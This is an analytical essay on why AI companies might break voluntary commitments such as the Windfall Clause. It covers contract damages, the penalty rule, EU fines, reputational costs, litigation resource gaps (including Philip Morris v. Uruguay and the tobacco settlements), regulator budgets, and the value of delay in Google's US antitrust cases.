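Economists and lawyers call this efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because the expected cost of breach is lower than the cost of performance. The name comes from cases where breach does some good. Suppose a seller has promised a machine for $100 to a buyer who would get $120 of use from it, and a stranger offers $150. The seller can sell to the stranger, pay the first buyer $20 for the lost gain, and leave nobody worse off. But this holds only if the seller is certain to pay in full. In the $20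 billion case, the company's saving is the counterparty's loss, and $1 billion goes to lawyers.

### What a court will award

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the usual remedy for a broken contract is expectation damages, meaning enough money to put the injured party where it would have been had the other side kept its word. If the payment date has passed, the court simply orders the company to pay the $20 billion, normally with interest, though the interest may not make up for the delay.

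Future losses are harder to recover. The claimant can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as a likely enough result of a breach. Lawyers call other losses too remote. If a loss depends on something that might never have happened, an English judge estimates the chance that it would have and awards damages in proportion, but awards nothing if the chance is merely speculative.

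If a firm broke its promise, the damages would depend on how likely the judge thought the promised payments had been. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching their imagined $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year for ever. They valued those payments in 2019 at about $65 billion if the profits came, and at $649 million after allowing for the 99% chance that they would not. If the firm signed the clause and then broke it, a judge who accepted the 1% estimate would award about $650 million, and a judge who thought the idea fanciful would award nothing. But if the firm's own researchers privately put the chance at 50%, the same arithmetic values the promise at more than $32 billion, so the firm would save far more by breaking it than it would pay in damages.

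A claimant in that position would prefer an order for specific performance. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), courts should ordinarily refuse such an order where damages would be an adequate remedy. The standard exceptions are land and ships, because money cannot buy an exact replacement. That reason does not apply to a promise to pay money.

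Judges also dislike orders they would have to supervise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order a supermarket company to keep a loss-making store open, although its lease required it to. The judges feared repeated hearings about whether the company was running the store properly. A promise to give safety priority would raise the same fear.

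### Why the contract cannot simply set a higher price

A contract could supply the missing multiplier by making a company that fails to pay $20 billion owe $38 billion, but a court would very probably refuse to enforce that term. Under the penalty rule, common-law judges strike out agreed sums that are, in the words of the UK Supreme Court, "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the promise kept. Wanting to punish the other side does not count as a legitimate interest. An older test, which the Supreme Court thought still adequate for simple clauses, also condemns the $38 billion term, because it requires a larger payment when the only breach is failing to make a smaller one.

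A judge strikes out a penalty clause entirely rather than reducing it to a reasonable amount, and the claimant gets ordinary damages, here the original $20 billion. Contract law therefore keeps D close to the size of the debt, but deterring a company that has an even chance of escape requires a D of nearly twice the debt.

The rule still allows some terms that make breaking a promise expensive. Talal El Makdessi sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, if he broke that promise he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and have to sell his other shares cheaply. The Supreme Court upheld both terms because the buyer had paid largely for goodwill that depended on his loyalty. In the same judgment it upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who overstayed in a free car park, although the overstay cost the operator nothing directly. Judges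 will also accept a somewhat higher interest rate on late payments, since a borrower in default is a worse risk.

Wording can also help a contract avoid the penalty rule, which covers only what a party owes for a breach. Suppose the contract sets the debt at $38 billion and takes off $18 billion for payment by 1 March. A company that pays late has then only missed a discount. But English judges look at the substance of a term, not its label, and American judges do much the same. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), a lender had agreed to waive a fee for early repayment if the borrowers made their monthly payments on time. The California Supreme Court held that the fee was really a penalty for paying late.

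### The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem

John Bridge applied these rules to the Windfall Clause in a series of posts that includes *England & Wales & Windfalls*. He wrote as a law student, considered only English law in detail, and wanted an experienced barrister to check his conclusions before anyone relied on them. He shelved the project in 2023. His argument is the breach inequality without R. A firm about to receive a windfall can pay the promised share for certain, or it can break the contract and accept some chance of paying that share plus legal costs. Breach is cheaper unless that chance is very high.

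Bridge expects judges to struggle to estimate a windfall. The claim that one firm will soon control more than 1% of world output may sound outlandish until it comes true, and the claimant would have to prove it largely from documents the firm holds. This difficulty mostly affects breaches that happen before the profits arrive. Bridge sees no such problem with payments already in arrears, and once a firm's accounts show a profit above the threshold, the clause's formula produces a definite debt. A firm that means to escape its promise therefore has reason to breach early, while it knows much more than any judge.

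Another weakness is easy to fix. English law enforces a promise given for nothing in return only if the firm made it by deed, a formal signed document, and even then a court won't order the firm to keep it (specific performance). The counterparty therefore needs to give something of real value in exchange.

The most troubling case is a sale of the technology, a tactic that companies in ordinary industries have used to escape their debts. Suppose a large shareholder thinks that one division has an 80% chance of soon producing AI that would trigger the clause, and few others agree. The shareholder gets the firm to sell the division to a second company, which has not signed the commitment, in return for shares in that company. The firm then passes those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend. The firm is left with little profit to share, while its shareholders still own a large part of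 the technology.

The claimant could ask a court to undo the sale, but English courts won't force a firm to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the claimant would have to prove that the buyer acted in bad faith. Judges can disregard a sham company set up to dodge an order, and insolvency law lets them reverse a sale made below value in order to keep assets from creditors. But a judge who doubts that the windfall is coming will probably think the price was fair.

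Bridge proposes several repairs but considers most of them weak. The parties could refer disputes about the chance of a windfall to a panel of experts, whose findings courts rarely overturn, but the firm would press for sceptics on the panel and would still know more than they did. The parties could also state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect, so that the firm could not deny it later. Bridge thinks a court would probably treat this statement as a disguised penalty, because it could lead to damages of billions of pounds for profits that nobody has yet made. That seems too pessimistic, since the statement sets no sum, but a judge might still refuse to be bound by a forecast.

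A clause naming specific performance as the main remedy would do little, because judges do not let a contract dictate when they grant it. A promise to issue a special class of shares would be stronger than a promise of cash, because English courts order the transfer of shares that the claimant cannot buy elsewhere. The firm's constitution would have to allow the new shares, and existing shareholders might object.

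Bridge's most useful suggestion is probably that the contract forbid particular acts outright and require notice of others, such as a day's warning before the firm transfers AI technology to anyone in return for shares. A missing notice is easy to prove, and a notice that arrives gives the counterparty a chance to ask for an injunction before the transfer. A day is very short for that, though, and the three weeks in California's agreement with OpenAI look much more practical. Bridge wants these express terms as a backstop because English judges tend to read general duties of good faith narrowly. American contract law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, so a clause under Delaware or California law might close some of the gaps that worry him.

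### Fines that scale with the company

The penalty rule does not bind a legislature, which can set D as high as it likes. The European Union sets its maximum fines as shares of a company's worldwide annual sales. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, allows up to 10%, or 20% for repeat offences. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allows up to 4%. The AI Act allows up to 7% for banned uses of AI and up to 3% for most other breaches. The 3% limit also covers breaches by developers of general-purpose models, whom the European Commission has been able to fine since August 2026. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly pace would be about $2 billion, or about two thousand times California's maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

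A cap set as a percentage of sales rises as a company's sales grow, but it amounts to a smaller share of profit for companies with higher margins. Ten per cent of sales is more than three years' profit for a supermarket chain with a 3% margin, about 30% of a year's profit for Alphabet, and a sixth of a year's profit for a company with a 60% margin.

Actual fines have been far below the caps. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), charging €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers who wanted to point customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The two fines total about $1 billion (McNeil, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*, 2026), while Alphabet's net income for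 2025 was $132.2 billion, according to Verdict. The table also includes an earlier fine against Google under ordinary competition law (Axios, *Google hit with $3.5B fine in EU over ad tech antitrust*, 2025), the first two DMA fines, against Apple and Meta (Compliance Week), and the largest GDPR fine, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Maximums and profits are based on each company's last full financial year before the fine.

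| Company and date | Law | Fine | Legal maximum | Time taken to earn the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2023 | GDPR | $1.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 20 days |
| Apple, April 2025 | DMA | $570 million | $39 billion | 2 days |
| Meta, April 2025 | DMA | $228 million | $16 billion | 1 day |
| Google, September 2025 | Competition law | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 13 days |
| Google, July 2026 | DMA | $1 billion | $40 billion | 3 days |

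Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts Google's EU competition fines over nearly two decades at €10.38 billion, about a month of the company's 2025 profit.

Alphabet's sales were somewhere near $950 billion between March 2024, when the DMA's duties took effect, and the July 2026 decision. If the disputed practices added profit equal to roughly 0.1% of that, they covered the fine. Nobody outside Google knows what compliance would have cost it, so small fines don't prove that the breaches were profitable.

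The order that came with the fine may matter more, because a company can pay a one-off fine and carry on as before. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. On 2025 sales, that is up to about $55 million a day, or $20 billion a year.

Companies change some of their conduct around the time of a fine. Before the decision, Google had rolled out new terms for app developers and begun testing changes to search, and the Commission called the search changes for shopping, hotels and flights "substantial progress towards compliance". Eunews (2026) reports that the Commission approved a compliance plan from the social network X in July 2026. Seven months earlier, X had been fined €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful and illegal online content. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces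 After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists that fine as the first under the law. These changes are hard to credit to the fines themselves. Google made its changes before its fine but more than two years after the Commission opened its investigation, which suggests that it was responding to the threat of an order and of larger penalties.

### When reputation does the work

Researchers can estimate R from share prices. In an event study, they compare how a share moved when bad news came out with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market that day. If the company's value falls by more than the fine, investors presumably expect it to lose business as well.

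For large technology companies the evidence is weak. Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, found that China's crackdown cut share returns substantially, while US and EU enforcement had no statistically significant effect. When the EU fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, Fortune (2017) described a 1% slide in Alphabet's shares as not huge. That drop was worth more than twice the fine, but Alphabet's shares often move that much for no obvious reason.

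Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a much larger effect among financial firms in Britain. Britain suited the study because, as the 2017 version notes, regulators announced each case only once, at its end, with full details of the penalty, so the news did not leak out in stages. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. The fines were small by later standards, so it would be a mistake to multiply a billion-dollar penalty by nine.

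The loss appeared only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, the announcement had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. The same researchers concluded in a VoxEU article that regulators should punish wrongs to third parties much more heavily, since the market doesn't punish them.

Some companies keep promises that no judge would enforce, because people who can take their business elsewhere can punish a company without going to court. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from seven troubled investment funds onto its own books. It had no contractual duty to rescue the funds, but a bank has to keep borrowing, and lenders who had expected it to stand behind its funds would have remembered if it hadn't. Staff can have the same power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract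 to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The pledge had no legal force, and Google removed it from its principles in February 2025.

R can also work against a promise. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used the control over the company that the founders had given it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors had left. Many of those employees held stakes in the company that were about to become very valuable. Their freedom to leave made it harder to keep the company under the nonprofit's control.

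Reputation would do little to enforce a Windfall Clause. Its beneficiaries are third parties in the sense that Armour and colleagues used, and the shareholders would gain from a default. At the odds in the invented case, a firm that owed $488 billion could expect to save about $243 billion by refusing to pay, so it would pay only if it expected to lose at least that much business by refusing. Customers might cause such a loss if they could switch to an equally good rival, but a firm with $5 trillion in annual profit probably would not have one.

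## Who can afford the fight

A firm that regrets a promise can lower its chance of having to pay by spending more on lawyers. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that such spending could defeat the Windfall Clause.

If a firm that had signed the clause earned $11 trillion in a year, Leike reckons it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that one year. The drafters work long beforehand on an ordinary budget. Even if they spent $10 million, a lavish sum for drafting a contract, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike calls this the legal offence/defence ratio, with the firm attacking the clause and its drafters defending it.

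Leike looked for a real case as lopsided and found nothing close. His best example is the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners in 1990 over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. One worked part-time in a bar and the other was an unemployed postal worker. They could not get legal aid, so they represented themselves, spending about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. They lost and were ordered to pay £40,000, though the judge upheld some of their accusations, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair. Leike puts the spending ratio below 1,000 to one, and on his figures it was probably nearer 100 to one. He suspects that a richer party can usually keep a more lopsided dispute out of court.

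Leike says he made up his windfall numbers, and the $10 trillion figure is too high. A firm that earned $11 trillion in O'Keefe and colleagues' 2060 example would owe about $1.7 trillion under the brackets they proposed, and it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. But it could still outspend a $10 million drafting budget by 170,000 to one, and no legal system has experience with a gap that large.

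### What the extra money buys

One reader replied to Leike that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a firm has hired excellent lawyers and gone through all the evidence, another billion dollars adds little, and the result depends on the judge and the facts. Court procedure supports this, since judges usually limit the length of briefs and hearings and tend to give both sides the same limits.

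That is a good answer about persuading a judge, but Leike was mainly worried about loopholes. A firm looking for a way round a contract can set a thousand lawyers to work separately, and only one has to succeed. He compares this to how big internet companies avoid tax. The comparison overstates the clause's weakness a little, because a tax code runs to thousands of pages and offers far more places to look. But a legislature can close a tax loophole the following year, while a claimant can't amend a contract without the firm's consent.

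The ratio also compares a drafting budget with a litigation budget that might be spent decades later. By then the claim would be valuable. A foundation with a good claim to $1.7 trillion could borrow against it, or sell part of it to investors who finance lawsuits. That is another reason for the clause to name a claimant, since a debt owed to everybody on Earth would come to only about $200 each. The clause could also make the firm pay the claimant's legal costs, which American courts don't normally order unless a contract or statute provides for it.

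Rich states might also join in. AI that earned one firm $11 trillion would presumably enlarge other economies too, and a government that expected a share of the windfall could easily pay for the case, though it might still have reasons to leave the firm alone.

### Repeat players

Money is only part of what makes a litigant strong. The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided litigants into one-shotters, such as a person injured in a car accident, and repeat players, such as the insurance company on the other side. The injured person goes to court once, with a great deal at stake. The insurer fights similar cases all the time, has little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the long run.

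A repeat player often writes the contract in dispute. It has specialists on hand and knows the court's staff, and opponents believe its threats because it has a reputation to maintain. It can also take risks in a single case because its wins and losses average out over many. Most importantly, it can influence the rules by settling the cases it expects to lose and fighting the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. Over the years, this shifts the case law in its favor.

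Galanter offered these ideas as conjectures. Later researchers tested them on appeal courts with a measure called net advantage, which accounts for appeal judges' tendency to uphold lower court decisions. If businesses win 40% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals win 20% of theirs against businesses, the businesses' net advantage is 20 points.

Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), reviewed earlier studies of who wins on appeal. In 16 American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970, the stronger party's advantage averaged only 5 points. In three federal appeal circuits in 1986, businesses led individuals by nearly 20 points but trailed the federal government by more than 40. In England's Court of Appeal, governments had a 25-point lead over companies, and companies had a 14-point lead over individuals. The pattern did not hold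 in the US Supreme Court, where results followed the justices' ideology, or in the Philippines, where individuals did better than either governments or businesses. In their own sample of federal appeals from 1925 to 1988, the three found that the stronger parties' advantage was remarkably steady, whichever political party had appointed most of the judges.

National governments did best in most of these courts, which is encouraging for a large overseer, but smaller governments did worse. In Canada's Supreme Court, big business had a net advantage of 15 points against all its opponents, while provincial governments had less than 4. In the state supreme courts, small local governments were slightly behind and big business was 6 points ahead. These comparisons are crude because court opinions rarely mention a party's wealth, so the researchers had to sort litigants by type, and a "business" could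 be a corner shop.

To find out why stronger parties win, Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, interviewed more than 60 federal appeal judges and gathered information on the backgrounds of lawyers in appeals from 1997 to 2002. Stronger parties hired better lawyers, who helped them win. The federal government had the largest advantage. The lawyers who argued its appeals had appeared in about 57 earlier ones on average, compared with 11 for the lawyers of multinational companies, though the companies' lawyers were somewhat more likely to have attended an elite law school.

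At least part of a government's advantage comes from employing people who have done the same kind of case many times, and a legislature can pay for that without matching a company's budget. But a dispute over a windfall would be new to everyone. The firm would also lose one advantage of Galanter's repeat player, because so much of its profit would depend on a single case. It would be a one-shotter with almost unlimited money, and we can infer little from ordinary appeals about how such a litigant would fare.

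### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

The best-documented fight between a very rich company and a small state began over cigarette packets. In 2005 Uruguay banned misleading words such as "light". Philip Morris's local subsidiary, Abal Hermanos, turned to colour-coded packets instead. The health ministry responded in 2008 by allowing only one version of each brand, so Abal could keep selling Marlboro Red but had to drop Marlboro Gold, Blue and Green. In 2009 a presidential decree required health warnings to cover 80% of the packet, up from 50%.

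Abal sent the health ministry five letters arguing that the rules were illegal, and sued in Uruguay's courts without success. In February 2010 Philip Morris took the dispute to the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The parent company is American, but the group's Swiss subsidiaries could bring a claim under Switzerland's investment treaty with Uruguay. The company claimed that Uruguay had taken the value of its trademarks without compensation and treated it unfairly. It asked for at least $22.3 million plus interest, or for an order that Uruguay withdraw the rules and compensate it for its losses up to then.

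The Conversation's *Philip Morris gets its ash kicked in Uruguay* compares Philip Morris International's gross revenue of $64 billion in 2010 with Uruguay's GDP of $32 billion. Like most such comparisons, this one is flawed because it matches sales with value added. Well over half of the revenue was also excise tax that the company collected for governments. Even without the tax, the company took in about $27 billion that year, more than twice as much as Uruguay's government.

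Uruguay nearly gave way before the case had properly started. Crosbie, Sosa and Glantz (2017) reconstructed the events in *Defending strong tobacco packaging and labelling regulations in Uruguay*, using legislation, press reports and 16 interviews. The company filed its claim about a week before a new president, José Mujica, took office, and then met privately with his ministers. In July 2010 the health minister announced that the government would drop the one-version rule and cut the warnings to 65% of the packet. Mujica said on the radio that he wanted to avoid hiring "lawyers at $1,500 an hour for several years".

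The previous president, Tabaré Vázquez, a cancer doctor who had brought in the rules, objected on television. Local health groups contacted the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American organisation funded by Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York. It offered money, and lawyers it sent to Montevideo told ministers they had a strong case. In October the government announced it would fight, and in November Bloomberg promised $500,000.

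One of this account's three authors worked for the Campaign, which was on the winning side, and the president's top officials refused to be interviewed, so it is hard to know how much the money mattered compared with the legal advice and Vázquez's intervention. It seems clear, though, that a government with a good case had publicly announced a retreat and cited the cost of lawyers.

The tribunal took until July 2016 to decide, and ICSID's *Award* (2016) dismissed every claim. The arbitrators held that a trademark lets its owner stop other people from using it but gives no absolute right to use it free of regulation. They also found that the company's business in Uruguay had kept most of its value and that the rules were a reasonable, good-faith way to protect health. *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, notes that all three arbitrators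 accepted the larger warnings. The company's appointee, Gary Born, thought the one-version rule arbitrary. He also thought Uruguay had denied the company justice, because two of the country's highest courts had contradicted each other and both had ruled against the company.

Philip Morris spent $16.9 million on the case and Uruguay $10.3 million. The tribunal ordered the company to reimburse $7 million of Uruguay's costs and to pay about $1.5 million in fees for the arbitrators and ICSID. Bloomberg covered $1.5 million of the remaining $3.3 million, so the Uruguayan state paid about $1.8 million. Uruguay could have paid for the defence alone, since the full $10.3 million was about $3 per inhabitant and the country estimated the direct health costs of smoking at $150 million a year. But in 2010 Mujica faced a large, certain bill with only a chance of recovering some of it six years later.

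The case cost Philip Morris about $25 million, more than the compensation it had claimed. The suit makes more sense as a repeat player's attempt to win a rule that would discourage other governments than as an attempt to recover money, but the ruling set a precedent against the company.

### Countries that waited

Other governments were watching. Australia passed a law requiring plain tobacco packets in 2011 and took two and a half years from announcing the plan to bringing it into force, according to *Regulatory Chill* (Kelsey, 2018). New Zealand raised almost the same idea in March 2011 and took seven years. According to a University of Otago summary of other research, completing the law took 53 months in New Zealand, 35 in the United Kingdom, 22 in Ireland, 20 in France and 18 in Australia.

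"Regulatory chill" means a government holding back from a rule because of legal threats or similar pressure. Kelsey, a law professor in Auckland who has acted as an expert for Māori claimants against a trade treaty, thinks this happened in New Zealand. She makes the claim cautiously, because it is very hard to prove why something didn't happen. New Zealand's government was lukewarm about plain packaging from the start, and it did eventually pass the law. Legal costs can't have been the only obstacle, since ministers expected to spend at most NZ$6 million (about US$5 million) defending the law, according to Managing IP's *New Zealand moves forward with plain packaging*. Kelsey also blames industry lobbying and official procedures that favour the least burdensome rule.

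Canada dropped a plan for plain cigarette packaging in 1994 after Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds threatened to bring a claim under the new North American trade agreement. Togo, whose whole economy was a small fraction of Philip Morris's revenue, received a letter threatening arbitration when it wanted pictures in its health warnings, according to *ISDS files Philip Morris* by the campaign group War on Want.

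Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II* (2016) disputed that the Philip Morris cases showed regulatory chill. Campaigners had held them up as the perfect example, it argued, yet Australia and Uruguay both won and kept their laws. That is a fair point about those two countries, but it is weaker evidence about governments that avoided disputes altogether, and a government without Uruguay's donors or Australia's treasury had more reason to do so. Other states also could not easily find out what a defence would cost. *ISDS Tobacco Litigation Costs* (2017) reports that the published ruling on costs in Australia's case had the figures blacked out.

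In 2015 Bloomberg and Bill Gates started a fund for low- and middle-income countries that tobacco companies had sued under trade agreements. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Anti-Tobacco Trade Litigation Fund* describes it as offering both money and technical help. Gates said in Bloomberg Philanthropies' launch statement that smaller countries lacked Australia's resources. The fund had $4 million, less than half of what Uruguay's defence cost. It could still make a threat less frightening, because a company could no longer assume that a poor country would face it alone.

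### Lawyers paid from the winnings

American states found another way to close the gap in resources in the 1990s. For forty years before that, cigarette makers had beaten almost every smoker who sued them. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money. The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer, dropped their case in 1992 after nine years, although the US Supreme Court had just allowed part of it to continue.

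In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the tobacco companies for what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies could not blame the state for choosing to smoke, which had been their best argument against individual smokers. Moore hired private lawyers on a contingency fee, meaning they paid the expenses and would earn nothing unless they won. About 40 states had sued by 1997. Several of them used the same private firms, so a document or expert witness paid for in one state's case could be used in the others. The companies could not exhaust 40 opponents one at a time, and each new suit added to what they might lose.

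Four states settled separately with the tobacco companies, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) of 1998, under which the companies still pay them every year. In December 1998 arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion in fees to the lawyers for Mississippi, Florida and Texas alone, between about a fifth and a third of what those states had won. The companies paid the fees on top of the settlements, over many years.

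Leike counted this $8 billion as the states' legal spending, which makes the states look much richer than they were. The defendants paid the money after they settled. During the cases, the states had only what their lawyers were willing to risk.

Hiring private lawyers on contingency sends public money, or money that might have been public, to a few firms, and it can tempt officials to choose those firms for bad reasons. Dan Morales, the Texas attorney general who had sued the tobacco industry, later went to prison after trying to steer legal fees from the case to a friend. In 2007, President George W. Bush barred federal agencies from hiring lawyers on contingency. California's Supreme Court allowed the practice in a 2010 public-nuisance case against makers of lead paint, as long as government lawyers kept control of the case.

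A contingency fee also requires a case that could recover money. Lawyers would compete to collect $488 billion under a Windfall Clause. Few would work unpaid for years to make OpenAI's safety committee meet more often, because that order would bring in no money for them to take a share of. Safety promises therefore depend more than others on a regulator's own budget.

### What the regulators have

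The table adds three regulators to the earlier comparison of the Federal Trade Commission's budget with Alphabet's operating income. Alphabet's income is shown at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, and the agencies' figures are the latest firm ones, from 2024 and 2025.

| Regulator | Money | Staff | Time Alphabet takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | $425 million a year | Roughly 1,200 | A day |
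| US Justice Department, Antitrust Division | $233 million a year | Roughly 800 | 13 hours |
| European Commission, AI Office | €46.5 million at its launch | About 125 | 3 hours |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act team | About €58 million a year | About 130, with a target of 200 | 4 hours |

The Commission planned for only about 80 people to enforce the Digital Markets Act, the law behind Google's €890 million fines.

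Alphabet doesn't spend its whole income on lawyers, and companies rarely reveal what they do spend. Apple had to in 2024, after it largely defeated an antitrust suit by Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*. It asked the court to make Epic pay its legal costs, under a term in the contract that Apple writes for app developers. Apple had spent about $82 million on the case, more than a third of the Antitrust Division's annual budget.

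The Division has nevertheless beaten Google twice, over search in 2024 and over advertising technology in 2025, while the Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta in November 2025. As in Delaware, a small budget probably limits how many cases an agency can bring more than its chance of winning each one. Other companies can see that an agency that has put its best lawyers on Google for five years has fewer available for other cases.

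One remedy is to make the companies help pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, each of the largest platforms pays a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income. On Alphabet's 2025 profit, that limit would be about $66 million, roughly what the Commission collected from all the platforms together for 2024. But companies can also challenge the fee itself. Meta and TikTok did, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

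### AI on both sides

Cheaper legal work ought to help whoever has less money. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools raised productivity by between 34% and 140% on most of the tasks. If a state's lawyers can read a million documents for a tenth of the old price, the strategy in the R.J. Reynolds memo works less well.

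But the trial compared students with and without the tools, not a rich side with a poor one. A company can use the same tools to file more motions and produce more documents for its opponent to read. Courts have also found hundreds of filings that cite cases an AI system invented, many of them from people without a lawyer, so the weakest litigants may be the most likely to misuse the tools.

An AI company has a further advantage because it may keep a better model for itself than any it sells. A contract could require the firm to give the claimant the same tools in a dispute, though the claimant might hesitate to plan its case on servers the firm controls.

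## How delay changes the value of a judgment

A company that expects to lose a lawsuit can still gain from delay. While the case goes on, it can keep using the money it owes or continue the behaviour it would have to change. The breach inequality, p·D + L + R < C, counts a sum paid in eight years the same as one paid tomorrow, so it overstates the cost of breach.

### Where the years go

Most delay in large cases comes from ordinary procedure. A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case or send it to another court. In December 2020, Texas sued Google over its advertising business in a federal court in Texas. A panel of judges moved the case to New York to join similar suits, and Texas got it back only in late 2023, after Congress passed a new law.

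Next, the two sides argue about which documents the company must hand over, which messages its lawyers may keep secret, and who has to testify. In the US government's case over Google's search engine, this stage lasted from late 2020 until June 2022, and the trial began more than a year later.

In complicated cases the judge often holds one trial on whether the company broke the law and another on what to do about it. This saves work if the company wins the first trial, but otherwise it adds a year or more. The company can then appeal and ask for a stay, an order that suspends the judgment until the appeal is over. If the appeal court finds a mistake, it often sends the case back for the trial court to decide the point again (a remand), and the loser can appeal the new decision too.

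The US government's case against Microsoft went through nearly all of this, although it reached trial unusually fast. The government sued in May 1998 and the trial began that October. In June 2000 the judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later the appeal court upheld the main finding of illegal monopoly but threw out the break-up order and sent the case to a new judge. The Justice Department gave up on a break-up and settled, and the new judge approved most of the settlement in November 2002. By then Netscape's web browser, which Microsoft had set out to crush, had lost nearly all its users.

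### What the wait is worth

A sum D paid after T years without interest is worth D/(1 + r)^T today, where r is the yearly return the company can earn on its money. If the company that owes $20 billion can earn 10% a year and the case lasts eight years, it needs to set aside only $9.3 billion now to have $20 billion when the case ends. With an even chance of never paying and $1 billion in legal costs, breach costs it an average of 0.5 × 9.3 + 1 = $5.7 billion, about half of what it would cost if the court ruled at once. Cigarette makers withheld some disputed settlement payments for 18 years, and with a delay that long, the $20 billion would be worth only $3.6 billion today.

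Interest offsets the effect of delay. If the court adds interest at a yearly rate i, the company eventually pays D(1 + i)^T, and the gain from waiting disappears when i equals r, here 10%. The company would still have its even chance of escape, so interest would have to run at about 19% to make breach cost as much as performance.

Courts award much less than that. American federal courts set interest after judgment at the yield on one-year Treasury debt, which was about 0.1% in 2021 and above 5% for part of 2023. State law usually governs interest on a contract claim before judgment. New York's rate is 9% and California's is 10% if the contract names no other rate, but both are simple interest, so the interest itself earns nothing. The table applies each rate for the full eight years.

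| Interest on the $20 billion | Value today of what the company would pay | Average cost of breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.3 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 4% compound (a federal rate typical of recent years) | $12.8 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 9% simple (New York) | $16.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 10% simple (California) | $16.8 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 10% compound | $20.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
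| 19.2% compound | $38.0 billion | $20.0 billion |

These figures depend heavily on r, and 10% is debatable. A company that delays payment is effectively borrowing from the claimant, so r could instead be the rate a bank would charge it. A company like Alphabet can borrow at around 5%, and at that rate California's interest makes waiting more expensive, raising the cost of the $20 billion judgment to $24.4 billion in today's money. But an AI company that is short of computing power may expect a far higher return on its money. At 30% a year, the same judgment would cost it only $4.4 billion in today's money, even with California's interest.

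The firm in the Windfall Clause example owes $488 billion a year. Even if the court added 4% interest, delaying one year's payment by twelve months would be worth about $27 billion to the firm, enough to cover very large legal fees.

### Google in the American courts

The US government has two monopoly cases against Google, one over search and one over the technology that places advertisements on websites ("ad tech").

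| Stage | Search | Ad tech |
|---|---|---|
| Government sues | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Trial begins | September 2023 | September 2024 |
| Judge finds an illegal monopoly | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Hearing on remedies begins | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Judge rules on remedies | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Time from lawsuit to remedies | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months |

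The search case concerns contracts under which Google paid phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which is one side's account, reports that Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive terms and ordered Google to share some of its data with rivals and to supply them with search results for five years. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also refused to ban the payments because he feared a ban would hurt the companies that receive them, although he thought it might help to restore competition.

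The year between Mehta's two rulings seems to have helped Google. He wrote that continued payments were "more palatable now than when the liability phase concluded", because AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than existing search engines had been. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover.

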